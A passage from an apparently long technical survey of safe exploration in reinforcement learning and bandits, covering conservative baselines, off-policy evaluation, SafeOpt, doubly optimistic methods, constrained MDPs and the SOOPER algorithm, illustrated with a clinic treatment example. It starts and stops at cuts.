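where y is the baseline's lowest cost and Δ its smallest gap. For a suitable neural network, Reg(T) grows only logarithmically, so the price of caution grows very slowly with time, whereas in the linear case it doesn't grow at all. A variant called C-FastCB replaces T in the first term with the total cost of the best policy, which is a large improvement when the best policy rarely fails.

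Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms for 5,000 rounds on six public classification datasets. Each class was an arm, with a loss of 0.01 for choosing the right class and 1 for choosing a wrong one. Both algorithms had lower regret than the conservative linear algorithm. In a comparison on four of the datasets, both satisfied the constraint, while versions without a safety check sometimes violated it.

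The baseline in these tests always named the same class, which makes the constraint easy to meet when there are many classes. With ten equally common classes, such a baseline has an average loss of about 0.90 per round. A 10% tolerance then allows an average loss of 0.99, and a learner that is wrong every time has a loss of only 1. The networks also differed from those in the theorem, because the authors left out a random perturbation that the proof uses after finding that it made little difference.

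### When today's treatment changes next week's patient

In an MDP, an action may look safe in one step and still lead to a state from which the learner can't meet the constraint. Returning to the baseline may not help immediately. If an experimental drug has weakened a patient, the patient begins the standard treatment in worse health than they would have had under that treatment alone.

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) first had to decide what the constraint should compare. No learner can guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall below 1 − α times those the baseline would actually have received, though this is the most natural demand. Even if the clinic already knows that treatment 1 is best and uses it from the start, there is a 20% chance that its first patient fails to recover while the first patient in an imagined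 baseline run is cured. Allowing for such luck would require a margin that grows with the square root of time, so the constraint would keep getting looser in absolute terms.

Comparing long-run averages isn't enough, because a policy with a good long-run average can do badly for a long time first. Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done would be fair, but the clinic sees only one run and can't estimate that average well. Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the sequence of policies π₁, …, πₜ that the learner used and ask what it would earn on average if someone ran it again from the same start:

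E[total reward | π₁, …, πₜ] ≥ (1 − α) · E[total reward | baseline].

When the problem comes in episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state, the condition is almost the same as in a bandit. Each policy has a value V, its expected total reward in one episode, and the values of the first k policies must add up to at least (1 − α)k times the baseline's value. The learner must satisfy this condition for every k with high probability.

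Their algorithm for problems without episodes, CUCRL2, builds on UCRL2. At the start of each learning phase, it computes UCRL2's optimistic policy from the set of plausible MDPs. It then evaluates the proposed policy, and every optimistic policy it has already used, in the plausible MDP where that policy would earn the least. It subtracts an allowance from each result for having started in a bad state. If the worst-case total is high enough, it runs the optimistic policy for the whole phase. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. CUCRL2 has to approve a policy before it knows how long the phase will last, so its stopping rule limits each phase to at most one step longer than the previous one.

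Regret still grows in proportion to √T, as for UCRL2, but the time spent on the baseline can now grow as √T too. The regret bound also depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another. The proof requires the environment to be ergodic under every policy. A clinic whose drugs can destroy a patient's kidneys doesn't meet this condition, so the baseline guarantee offers no protection against traps. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without episodes could work under a weaker assumption.

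The test of CUCRL2 used a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, with the algorithm deciding each month how many to order. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 often violated it. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluated old policies with new data, which improves performance but isn't covered by the regret proof.

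### How much longer the baseline phase becomes

The framework of Yang and colleagues, which gave the clinic its 35 cures of credit in the previous section, also applies to MDPs. Suppose an ordinary learning algorithm's regret after m episodes is at most C√m, and the baseline has value V₀ and falls short of the best policy by Δ₀. The same calculation then gives C²/(4αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) baseline episodes and an added regret of order

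C²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

The lower bound for conservative learners has the same form, with C taken from a lower bound on ordinary regret. The price of caution in any setting therefore depends on C², which measures how hard the setting is to learn:

| Setting | C² for a known algorithm | C² in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | K | K |
| Linear bandit with d features | d² | d² |
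| MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode | H³SA | H³SA |
| MDP with transitions and rewards linear in d features | d³H⁴ | d²H³ |

The bounds in the first three rows match up to constants and logarithmic factors, so CLUCB and CLUCB2 are close to the best possible in the worst case. For episodic MDPs, the 2020 analysis by Garcelon and colleagues had S²AH⁵ in place of H³SA. With ten states and ten steps per episode, S²AH⁵ is a thousand times larger.

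Even the improved number is large. Suppose each patient makes ten weekly visits and can be in any of ten conditions, and the clinic has five treatments. The standard policy averages five good weeks per patient, and the best policy averages six. With a tolerance of 10% and omitted constants of 1, the clinic would need to treat about 17,000 patients with the standard policy before it could explore freely, compared with about 700 in the bandit version. The lower bound is of the same order, so a better algorithm could reduce this number substantially only on problems easier than the worst case.

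### Testing a policy on old records

The methods for MDPs described so far need a model of how patients respond, and good models are hard to build when states and actions are continuous. Another way to check a policy is to reuse records of what happened under earlier policies. The usual technique, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For N episodes recorded under the baseline, the estimated value of a new policy π is

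V̂(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₕ π(aₕ | sₕ) / π_b(aₕ | sₕ).

Rᵢ is the total reward in episode i, π_b is the baseline, and the product runs over all the steps of the episode. The probabilities of the patient's responses are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the clinic doesn't need to know them. The estimate is right on average if the baseline has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. A clinic that has only used its standard treatment therefore can't use its records to evaluate any other treatment.

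Even with some variety in the records, the estimate quickly becomes unreliable as episodes get longer. Suppose doctors have given drug B at 10% of visits and drug A at the rest, whatever the patient's condition, and the clinic wants to evaluate a policy that gives each drug half the time. The weight of a patient's record is multiplied by 5 for every visit with drug B and by 0.56 for every visit with drug A. The estimate then depends mostly on the few patients who happened to get drug B many times.

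*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) uses an error margin proportional to √(D/N), where D is the average squared weight and N is the number of records. In this example, D is about 2.8 for one visit and that number to the tenth power, about 27,000, for ten. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 6% of the highest possible reward for one visit, but more than five times the highest possible reward for ten. The paper already caps the largest weights, which makes the estimate less erratic but biased. When rewards can't be negative, the cap can only lower the estimate on average. A low estimate is safer for a check than a high one, though it may lead the check to reject a good policy.

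*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) turns this approach into an algorithm called COPTIMIST. It pools the records from all earlier policies, picks the policy with the highest upper bound on performance, and runs it only if the lower bounds on all the policies used so far add up to enough to meet the baseline guarantee. Its provable guarantees need no model, but they require every policy it might choose to overlap sufficiently with the earlier ones.

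In a small grid world, COPTIMIST never broke the constraint but had more regret than a model-based algorithm. On a standard task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, it again kept the constraint, with a tolerance of 50%. Its error margins were capped at a chosen value, because with wider margins it needed more than 5,000 episodes to reach a good policy. A version for larger problems replaces importance sampling with neural networks that predict a policy's value, and treats disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. In simulated running and hopping tasks, this version explored safely "most of the time", but it has no formal guarantee.

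### How often to check

So far the learner has had to keep its running total above the minimum at every moment. Garcelon and colleagues argue that this is often too strict, since a manager may look at the results only every few days. In their checkpoint version of CLUCB2, the learner may count in advance the credit it would earn by using the baseline until the next check. If the clinic checks after every 100 patients, it can experiment on the first ten, provided that the other 90 get the standard treatment. The worst plausible total is then 45 cures, exactly the minimum. The clinic learns sooner, but it might cure none of its first ten patients. The added regret in the theorem disappears if the checks are far enough apart, but if they can come at any time, the learner must meet the constraint in every round and gains nothing from the checkpoint version.

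For patients, even the constraint on the running total may be too loose. Take the clinic with ten weekly visits, where the standard policy gives an average of 0.5 good weeks per visit and the tolerance is 10%. After nine patients on the standard policy, the clinic has an expected total of 45 good weeks, exactly the minimum for ten patients. The table shows which policies it could then choose for the tenth:

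| Expected good weeks for patient 10 | Running total | Limit per patient (4.5) | Limit per visit (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every visit | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 0 at the first two visits, then 0.6 at each | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 0.48 at every visit | allowed | allowed | allowed |

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the limit to every episode. The paper notes that most earlier algorithms save credit by running the baseline first, which doesn't help when credit can't carry over between episodes. A learner can still explore by randomising. If no policy is worth less than 0, the learner can run an untested one with 10% probability and the baseline otherwise, and the expected value stays at 4.5 or more. But this satisfies the limit only if the random draw counts as part of the policy. A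 patient drawn for the untested policy may still get the course of treatment in the first row.

A limit on each round leaves even less room to explore. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* assumes that the available actions form a continuous range, so a learner can move slightly away from the baseline, as a doctor might adjust a dose. If expected rewards are linear and never negative, moving one tenth of the way towards any other action lowers the expected reward by at most 10% of the baseline's, which is safe under a 10% limit.

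Learning through small moves takes longer. A move of one tenth changes the expected reward by only a tenth as much as the full move, while the random variation between patients stays the same, so measuring the effect equally well takes 100 times as many patients. Under the constraint on the running total, the clinic could instead give the full change to every tenth patient, which takes only ten times as many. Small moves aren't possible if the choice is between separate drugs.

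*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the per-round limit to learning several tasks together. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends it to a network whose members all use the same action but get different rewards. In the network, the limit applies only to the average reward. If five clinics adopted a treatment that cured 60% of patients at four of them and none at the fifth, the average cure rate would be 48%, and the treatment would count as safe in every round if the required minimum were 48% or lower.

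## How can a learner avoid unsafe actions it has never tried?

The baseline constraint applies only to reward, so it doesn't cover harm that the reward leaves out, such as bleeding. Many researchers therefore give each action two unknown values, a reward and a safety value, and require the safety value to stay above a limit every time the learner acts. To meet that requirement when it tries a new action, the learner has to predict the action's safety value from the actions it has already tried.

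### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Call the expected reward of an action f(x), its safety value g(x) and the limit h. The learner keeps confidence bounds on both values. In each round, the most common design picks

the x with the highest U_f(x), among those with L_g(x) ≥ h,

where U_f is the upper bound on reward and L_g the lower bound on safety. The actions that pass the test form the safe set. Inside it, a disappointing trial costs only some reward, so the learner can explore optimistically as UCB1 does. Outside it, a trial might cause harm, so the learner stays out until the worst plausible safety value is good enough.

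The rule fails if nothing links one action to another. Suppose the clinic allows serious bleeding in at most one patient in a hundred. An untried treatment might cause it in every patient, so the clinic can't try the treatment, and the lower bound never improves. The learner needs an assumption that lets it use results for one action as evidence about another.

### SafeOpt: expanding from a safe starting point

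The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*), which relies on similar actions having similar results. Suppose treatment 1 consists of two drugs, and the clinic must choose how many hours to leave between them. A blood test gives a safety score, and the average score for the chosen interval must be at least 0.5. The clinic knows that an interval of 4 hours is safe.

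SafeOpt also needs a smoothness limit L, known as a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the score can change:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

Suppose L is 0.1 per hour and tests show that the score at 4 hours is at least 0.8. The score at 7 hours is then at least 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, which just meets the limit. SafeOpt certifies every interval within 3 hours of the tested one, from 1 hour to 7. It can then test 7 hours, and if the score there turns out better than the worst case, the safe set grows again:

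| Interval tested | Lower bound on its score | Longest interval certified |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.8 | 7 hours |
| 7 hours | 0.7 | 9 hours |
| 9 hours | 0.6 | 10 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.5 | 10 hours |

The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Before any tests, it gives most of its weight to smooth curves. Each test result shifts weight towards the curves that pass near it. The weighted average of the curves is the prediction μ(x), and their spread σ(x) measures the uncertainty, which is small near tested points and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt uses the bounds μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), where a larger β gives wider, more conservative bounds. It also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the safe set never shrinks.

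In each round, SafeOpt looks within the safe set for actions that might be the best and actions that might enlarge the set. An action might be the best if its upper bound on reward is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe action. It might enlarge the set if a score equal to its upper bound would certify a new action as safe. If the clinic already knows that the score at 4 hours lies between 0.8 and 0.85, more tests there could certify intervals up to 7.5 hours at most, which adds no new option if it schedules drugs by the hour. But the score at 7 hours might be as high as 0.9, which would certify intervals up to 11 hours. SafeOpt tests whichever of these actions has the widest confidence interval.

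A learner that always chooses the action with the highest upper bound on reward within the safe set can get stuck. Sui and colleagues tried this rule on 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points for each, and it did worse on average than SafeOpt. The actions at the edge of the safe set often looked unrewarding, so the rule sometimes never tested them and never found out what lay beyond. In the same paper's test on real film ratings, SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film that the user had rated below the safety limit, whereas an optimistic method without a safe set quickly did.

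The limit in the original paper applies to the reward itself, so f and g are the same function. Later versions separate them, as in the clinic's example. In the original setting, SafeOpt has two guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every action it tests is safe, and after enough tests it finds an action within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The number of tests t is enough when

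t / (βγ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε².

N is the number of safely reachable actions, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and γ measures how much the learner can find out about the curve after t tests. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many tests.

### Safe linear bandits

In a safe linear bandit, both reward and safety follow a linear model like the one in CLUCB, so a few tests near a safe mixture of drugs also give information about very different mixtures. The learner estimates reward using the most favourable plausible weights and safety using the least favourable.

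Khezeli and Bitar, whose limit at every step came up earlier, designed one of the first such algorithms. Like the original SafeOpt, it limits the expected reward instead of a separate safety value. It starts with a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀ and must keep the expected reward above a lower threshold b. To explore, Khezeli and Bitar use small moves like those described earlier, from a known safe action towards a random one:

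x = (1 − ρ) · x_safe + ρ · x_random.

The share ρ has to be small enough that even the worst random action can't bring the mixture's expected reward below b. In the simulation, the baseline's expected reward was 2.24 and the threshold b was 20% lower, so the mixture's could drop by at most 0.448. The expected rewards of any two available actions differed by at most 2, so ρ could be 0.448/2 = 0.224.

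Once the algorithm has explored enough in every direction, it plays the action with the highest estimated reward, provided that this action's lower bound is above b. Unlike the common design, it is greedy about reward rather than optimistic. One practical reason is that finding the action with the highest upper bound in a continuous range is NP-hard in general, while finding the one with the highest lower bound is easy.

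The algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most of order √T · log T, close to the best possible rate of √T. In 250 simulated runs, it never went below the threshold. CLUCB, whose limit applies only to the running total, fell below it early on. But CLUCB initially had lower regret, because the stricter limit slowed the first algorithm down.

### Safe exploration in MDPs

SafeOpt can test any certified action at any time. A robot can't, because it has to travel to a place before it can test it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, extends SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The algorithm knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It visits a new state only if three conditions hold:

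- the Gaussian process and the smoothness limit certify the state as safe;
- the robot can get there from the states it already considers safe;
- from there, it can get back to those states through certified states only.

SafeMDP picks the most uncertain state among those that meet these conditions and might enlarge the safe set, then takes the shortest safe path to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck.

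Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of real Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the simulated rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. When they dropped the return condition, the rover soon reached a place it couldn't safely leave. When they dropped the safety limit instead, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version that kept both conditions but didn't seek out states that would enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

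These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem, because *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* used much narrower confidence bounds than the proof requires. With β fixed at 2, the bounds are about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. Under the model, a move whose lower bound lies exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. A stricter limit, 25 degrees instead of the 30 the rover could climb, gave some protection. The team also tuned the model to get both safety and good coverage, which a rover on unknown ground couldn't do by trial and error.

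### No safe start, no safe set

All these methods need at least one action known to be safe. Without one, and without assumptions about the function, Sui and colleagues call the problem "clearly a hopeless task". Smoothness alone doesn't help, because it only limits how much an untested action can differ from a tested one.

Khezeli and Bitar point out that a learner can always construct a baseline in a formal sense. If it knows that the weights have length at most S, then the expected reward of an action x is at least −S‖x‖. But the safety threshold has to be lower than this bound, and for most purposes a threshold that low would permit almost any action. In practice the baseline comes from experience, such as the clinic's records, so there may be no baseline for a drug that no person has ever taken.

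The starting action must also be safe by some margin. If the score at 4 hours were exactly 0.5, the smoothness rule couldn't certify any other interval. In safe linear bandits, this margin can be measured as the distance M that the learner can move from its starting action in any direction and still be safe. The usual regret bound for pessimistic methods over T rounds is of order √T/M, so halving M doubles the bound.

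### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the clinic believes that the safety score changes by at most 0.1 per hour, but it can actually change by 0.2. The clinic certifies 7 hours based on a score of 0.8 at 4 hours, although the true score at 7 hours could be as low as 0.2. The guarantee no longer holds, and the data may show no sign of the error before the clinic tries the longer interval. If the clinic instead guesses too high, say 0.4 per hour, it can certify only intervals within 45 minutes of the tested one, so a clinic that schedules drugs in whole hours could never try a new interval.

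SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a second smoothness constant, which is even harder to know. This constant, B, is an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that are taller or change more sharply. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they usually know about a system. In their experiments, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

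Most users of SafeOpt have avoided the theoretical bounds altogether. The original formula is

β = 2B + 300γ · ln³(t/δ).

Suppose the true score at 4 hours is 0.8, each measurement is off by at most 0.1, and δ = 0.05. To certify 5 hours, the clinic needs to know that the score at 4 hours is at least 0.6. Even with B and γ as low as 1, the formula would require about 280,000 measurements at 4 hours. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that every implementation they knew of instead used a rule of thumb, typically two standard deviations, which loses the guarantee. They showed in simulations that the true function can then fall outside the supposed confidence bounds, even in fairly easy problems.

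Fiedler and colleagues recommend a newer formula that requires far fewer measurements. In the same example, it requires fewer than 10 if B is 1 and about 50 if B is 10. This solves the problem of excessive caution, but the clinic still has to know B.

Their alternative, LoSBO, uses only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error to decide what is safe. If a single test at 4 hours gives 0.8 and can't be off by more than 0.1, the true score is at least 0.7, so intervals up to 2 hours away are safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose among them, so a poor model slows learning but causes no violations. Engineers can sometimes get a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation. The method fits medicine less well, especially when the result is only whether a patient bled. Each patient's result is then 0 or 1 and can differ from the underlying rate by almost the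 whole scale.

Other researchers estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this in a safe optimisation algorithm that needs no limit on the norm in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas earlier work had guarantees only for the estimate. However, the data come from actions that the learner already considers safe. A curve can be gentle there and drop sharply just outside, so the learner still needs some assumption about the untested part.

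### Better options beyond an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can also miss the best option even when every assumption is correct. Suppose the safety score falls to 0.4 at 11 and 12 hours, returns to 0.5 at 13, and reaches 0.8 at 16, where the treatment also cures the most patients. Starting from 4 hours, SafeOpt certifies intervals up to 10 hours and stops. More tests of those intervals wouldn't help, because the results would fit a curve that stays below the limit from 11 hours on just as well as they fit the true curve.

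Sui and colleagues account for this in their definition of success, which compares SafeOpt only with the best action it could safely reach. The clinic could fully meet that standard and still be using a much worse interval than 16 hours, with no sign that a better one existed.

The learner can get stuck even if the region in between is safe. If the score were 0.55 from 10 to 13 hours, testing an interval would certify only the next half hour, so a clinic limited to whole hours couldn't cross. A variant of SafeOpt also certifies an action when the Gaussian process's own lower bound is above the limit, which might let the clinic cross. But this variant relies more heavily on the bounds, which are hard to set correctly.

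Information from elsewhere can let a learner explore the second region. If another hospital's records show that 16 hours is safe, the clinic can add it to the starting set and expand from both sides. Separate safe regions don't occur in safe linear bandits with a continuous range of actions, because the actions that satisfy a set of linear limits form a single connected region. The rover's problem is harder than the clinic's, because it would have to drive through the unsafe ground even if it knew the far side was safe.

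### Doubly optimistic methods

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, take the opposite view of uncertain safety. Their learner may use any action that could still be safe, and it picks

the x with the highest U_f(x), among those with U_g(x) ≥ h.

This method uses the upper bound on safety instead of the lower bound, but otherwise follows the common design. The learner needs no safe starting point and no smoothness assumption, so it can work with separate drugs. But it will sometimes take unsafe actions, though there is a theoretical limit on how often.

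An unsafe treatment drops out once there is enough evidence that it is too risky, and the learner also stops choosing it once there is enough evidence that it cures too few people. Whichever happens sooner sets the limit. Over T patients, the expected number who receive the treatment is at most about

ln T / max(d(cure rate, best safe cure rate), d(harm rate, permitted rate)),

where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easy it is to tell two rates apart. The first d counts only if the cure rate is below the best safe one, and the second only if the harm rate is above the permitted one.

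Suppose treatment 1 is safe and cures 60% of patients, while treatment 2 cures 40% and causes serious bleeding in 5%, against a permitted 1%. The two terms are then 0.081 for the cure rate and 0.041 for the bleeding rate. Out of 10,000 patients, about 114 would receive treatment 2, and about 6 of them would bleed. If treatment 2 instead cured 70%, only its bleeding rate would count against it, so about 223 patients would receive it and about 11 would bleed. As under UCB1, a disproportionate share of these cases would occur early.

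Chen and colleagues compared their method with two others that choose actions at random and require only that the draw be safe on average. In one simulation of 50,000 rounds, their method used the unsafe arm about 550 times and the others at least 8,000 times. The others were designed for a different goal, which allows some use of an unsafe arm if safer arms offset it.

Another simulation used results from a real trial of an arthritis drug at five doses. The permitted infection rate was 21%, which made the 25 mg and 300 mg doses unsafe. The formula gives a limit of about 880 unsafe treatments for 50,000 patients. With a permitted rate of 20%, the 150 mg dose would have been unsafe too, by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues expected the learner to then need around 100,000 patients before it gave that dose to fewer than a third of them.

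### The trade-off when actions vary continuously

When a learner can adjust a dose freely, the best safe dose usually lies exactly at the limit. Because the data are noisy, after t tests the learner knows the limit only to within about 1/√t. Each time, it either errs on the side of caution and loses a little reward or exceeds the limit slightly. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) use this to prove that for any algorithm there are problems where either the total lost reward or the total violation over T tests is at least of order √T. This holds even when all the clearly wrong choices are easy to rule out.

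Pessimistic methods pay this price in reward, and doubly optimistic ones pay it in safety:

| | Pessimistic about safety | Doubly optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Known safe region at the start | required | not required |
| Total lost reward | of order √T/M | of order log² T |
| Total violation | none, with high probability | of order √T |
| Total violation beyond a fixed tolerance | none, with high probability | of order log² T |

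The bottom row matters if small violations are harmless. A doubly optimistic learner may keep exceeding the limit slightly for as long as it runs, but it rarely exceeds it by more than any fixed amount. Chen's 2024 dissertation, *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, extends these results to generalized linear models, which cover some curved relationships.

Over 10,000 rounds of simulation, a pessimistic algorithm called Safe-LTS never broke the limit but lost more than 7,000 units of reward, about 35% of what the best safe action would have earned. The doubly optimistic algorithm lost essentially no reward, and its violations added up to about 800. Chen and colleagues consider this total mild relative to the very large gain in reward. But the violations average 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5, or about 16% over the limit, which would be a lot for some drugs.

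### When each approach is reasonable

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to treat some limits as soft. Exceeding a limit slightly often makes almost no difference, as when a patient's liver score drops a little further than the doctors intended. Also, a limit on average risk does not protect every patient, because individual responses vary.

Both reasons apply to small violations, but at the start a doubly optimistic learner can identify the actions that are far over the limit only by trying them. That is acceptable when the harm is nausea or customers abandoning a website, but not when it is kidney failure. In an environment with traps, the learner would enter them just as R-MAX does. The pessimistic design is better for severe harm, provided that there is a safe start and someone can defend the smoothness assumption. When the harm is mild, the reward lost by using the pessimistic design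 is hard to justify.

Neither approach works for a new drug with possibly fatal side effects. No earlier result shows that the drug is safe, and nobody would accept a few deaths for the sake of learning, so the evidence has to come from outside the learning process. The linear algorithm by Chen and colleagues can use such evidence as a fixed limit, such as a maximum dose from toxicity tests on laboratory organisms. It never exceeds that dose and is optimistic about side effects only below it.

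## Do the guarantees hold with neural networks and real machines?

Most proofs so far cover small or simple problems, such as choosing among five treatments or exploring a map with finitely many places. Proofs are harder for a walking robot, because dozens of continuous measurements describe its state and engineers usually need a neural network to predict what its actions will do. Researchers have proved guarantees for such machines too, but those guarantees hold only if the learner's uncertainty estimates are right, and nobody can prove that for a neural network. In experiments, some methods have kept average harm below a limit throughout learning, but individual violations remain common on hard tasks.

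### A limit on average cost

Most of this work uses a constrained MDP, which attaches a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward to each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ · c(s₁, a₁) + γ² · c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d,

where d is the limit and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained MDPs as the standard framework for safe exploration. If designers instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, the system learns unsafe behaviour when the penalty is too small and may learn nothing when it is too large. They also object to two approaches covered earlier. A minimum on total reward, like the baseline constraint, does not separate how well a system does its job from how safe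 it is. A rule that every mistake must be reversible forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

A limit on expected cost still permits individual violations. Tests on simulated robots often use a limit of 25 per episode, and in some, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in a hazard zone. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazard zones in every episode meets this limit. So does a robot that avoids them in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps there in the tenth. A limit on the probability of a high total cost would rule out the second robot but not the first. An expected-cost limit of zero would rule out both, because costs can't be negative and cancel out.

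### Learning safety from violations

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to keep neural-network policies within such a limit during training. At each step, the method, CPO, considers only policies close to the current one, because it can estimate their costs from existing data. Among those that meet the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If none does, it takes a recovery step that reduces the cost as much as possible, regardless of reward. The theoretical version of the update provably improves the reward and satisfies the constraint. The practical algorithm only approximates this update, and the paper reports training networks with thousands of parameters while "approximately satisfying constraints".

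OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests for such methods. In each of its 18 environments, a simulated robot must do a task while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes at random every episode. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over the whole of training as well as the final policy's reward and cost, because a policy that ends up safe may have caused accidents earlier in training. To their surprise, CPO did worse than simpler Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raise the penalty while the measured cost is above the limit, and lower it when the cost is below.

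A Lagrangian method raises the penalty only after the robot has exceeded the limit, and the robot learns which places are dangerous by entering them. OpenAI had hoped for systems that learn to avoid accidents without having any. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that this is almost impossible without some prior model of the environment.

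Newer methods have fewer violations. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects a tendency to underestimate future costs, and significantly reduced violations in Safety Gym. But its cost limit was 25, so a run could include collisions and still stay within the limit. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses an ensemble, a group of networks that model the same environment, to adjust unsafe actions. It had far fewer violations than competing methods in simulated hopping and walking tasks, but it still had some.

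### SOOPER: handing over before the limit is reached

Wendl and colleagues give the learner more to start with. Their algorithm, SOOPER, begins with a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action aₜ, it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action now and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. If the inequality holds, the learner takes the action; otherwise, it takes the fallback policy's action.

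Suppose the clinic allows each patient an expected total of 10 side-effect points over a course of treatment, ignoring γ for simplicity. After four weeks a patient has 6 points, and the learner proposes a higher dose. If this dose followed by cautious treatment would add 3 points on a pessimistic estimate, the total is 9 and the patient gets the higher dose. If the estimate is 5 points, the total is 11 and the patient gets the cautious treatment instead. The learner can therefore try doses that the fallback policy would never use, as long as the fallback policy could still finish the course within the limit.

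Finding the worst of all plausible models would take too much computation. SOOPER instead predicts the future with its best single model and charges extra for uncertainty, so that each step costs

c(s, a) + λ · σ(s, a),

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. If λ is large enough, the resulting estimate is at least as high as the worst plausible cost.

The learner improves its policy inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. Each simulated run ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the learner then receives the lowest reward the fallback policy could plausibly collect from there. The learner therefore does better if it finds a safe way to continue without the fallback. A bonus for uncertain steps makes it explore optimistically. Unlike the earlier method ActSafe, SOOPER pursues reward while it explores, so Wendl and colleagues can bound its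 regret over the entire learning process.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N.

Γ measures how much the learner can find out about the environment from its data. Γ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of N for the average regret per episode to shrink to zero. Such slow growth is plausible only if the environment responds very smoothly to actions.

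### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires random disturbances to follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. It also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a known upper limit B on the norm of the dynamics, which is as hard to determine here as it is for SafeOpt. The fallback policy must stay within the cost limit in every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the limit.

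Finally, the model must be well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within β · σ of its prediction for every state and action in every episode. With Gaussian processes, this follows from the smoothness assumptions. The practical version of SOOPER instead uses an ensemble of neural networks and takes their disagreement as σ. Wendl and colleagues found the resulting estimates reliable in practice, but no theorem guarantees that they are.

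The theorem also requires a very large λ. Suppose four numbers describe the state, γ is 0.99, β is 1, each step costs at most 1 and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula then gives a λ of about 3,000. An uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of that standard deviation, would add about 3 to the assumed cost of a step, though no step can cost more than 1. The fallback policy would therefore keep choosing the actions until almost no uncertainty remained. In the experiments, λ is an adjustable setting, and raising it made SOOPER keep to the limit more consistently but earn less reward.

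### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

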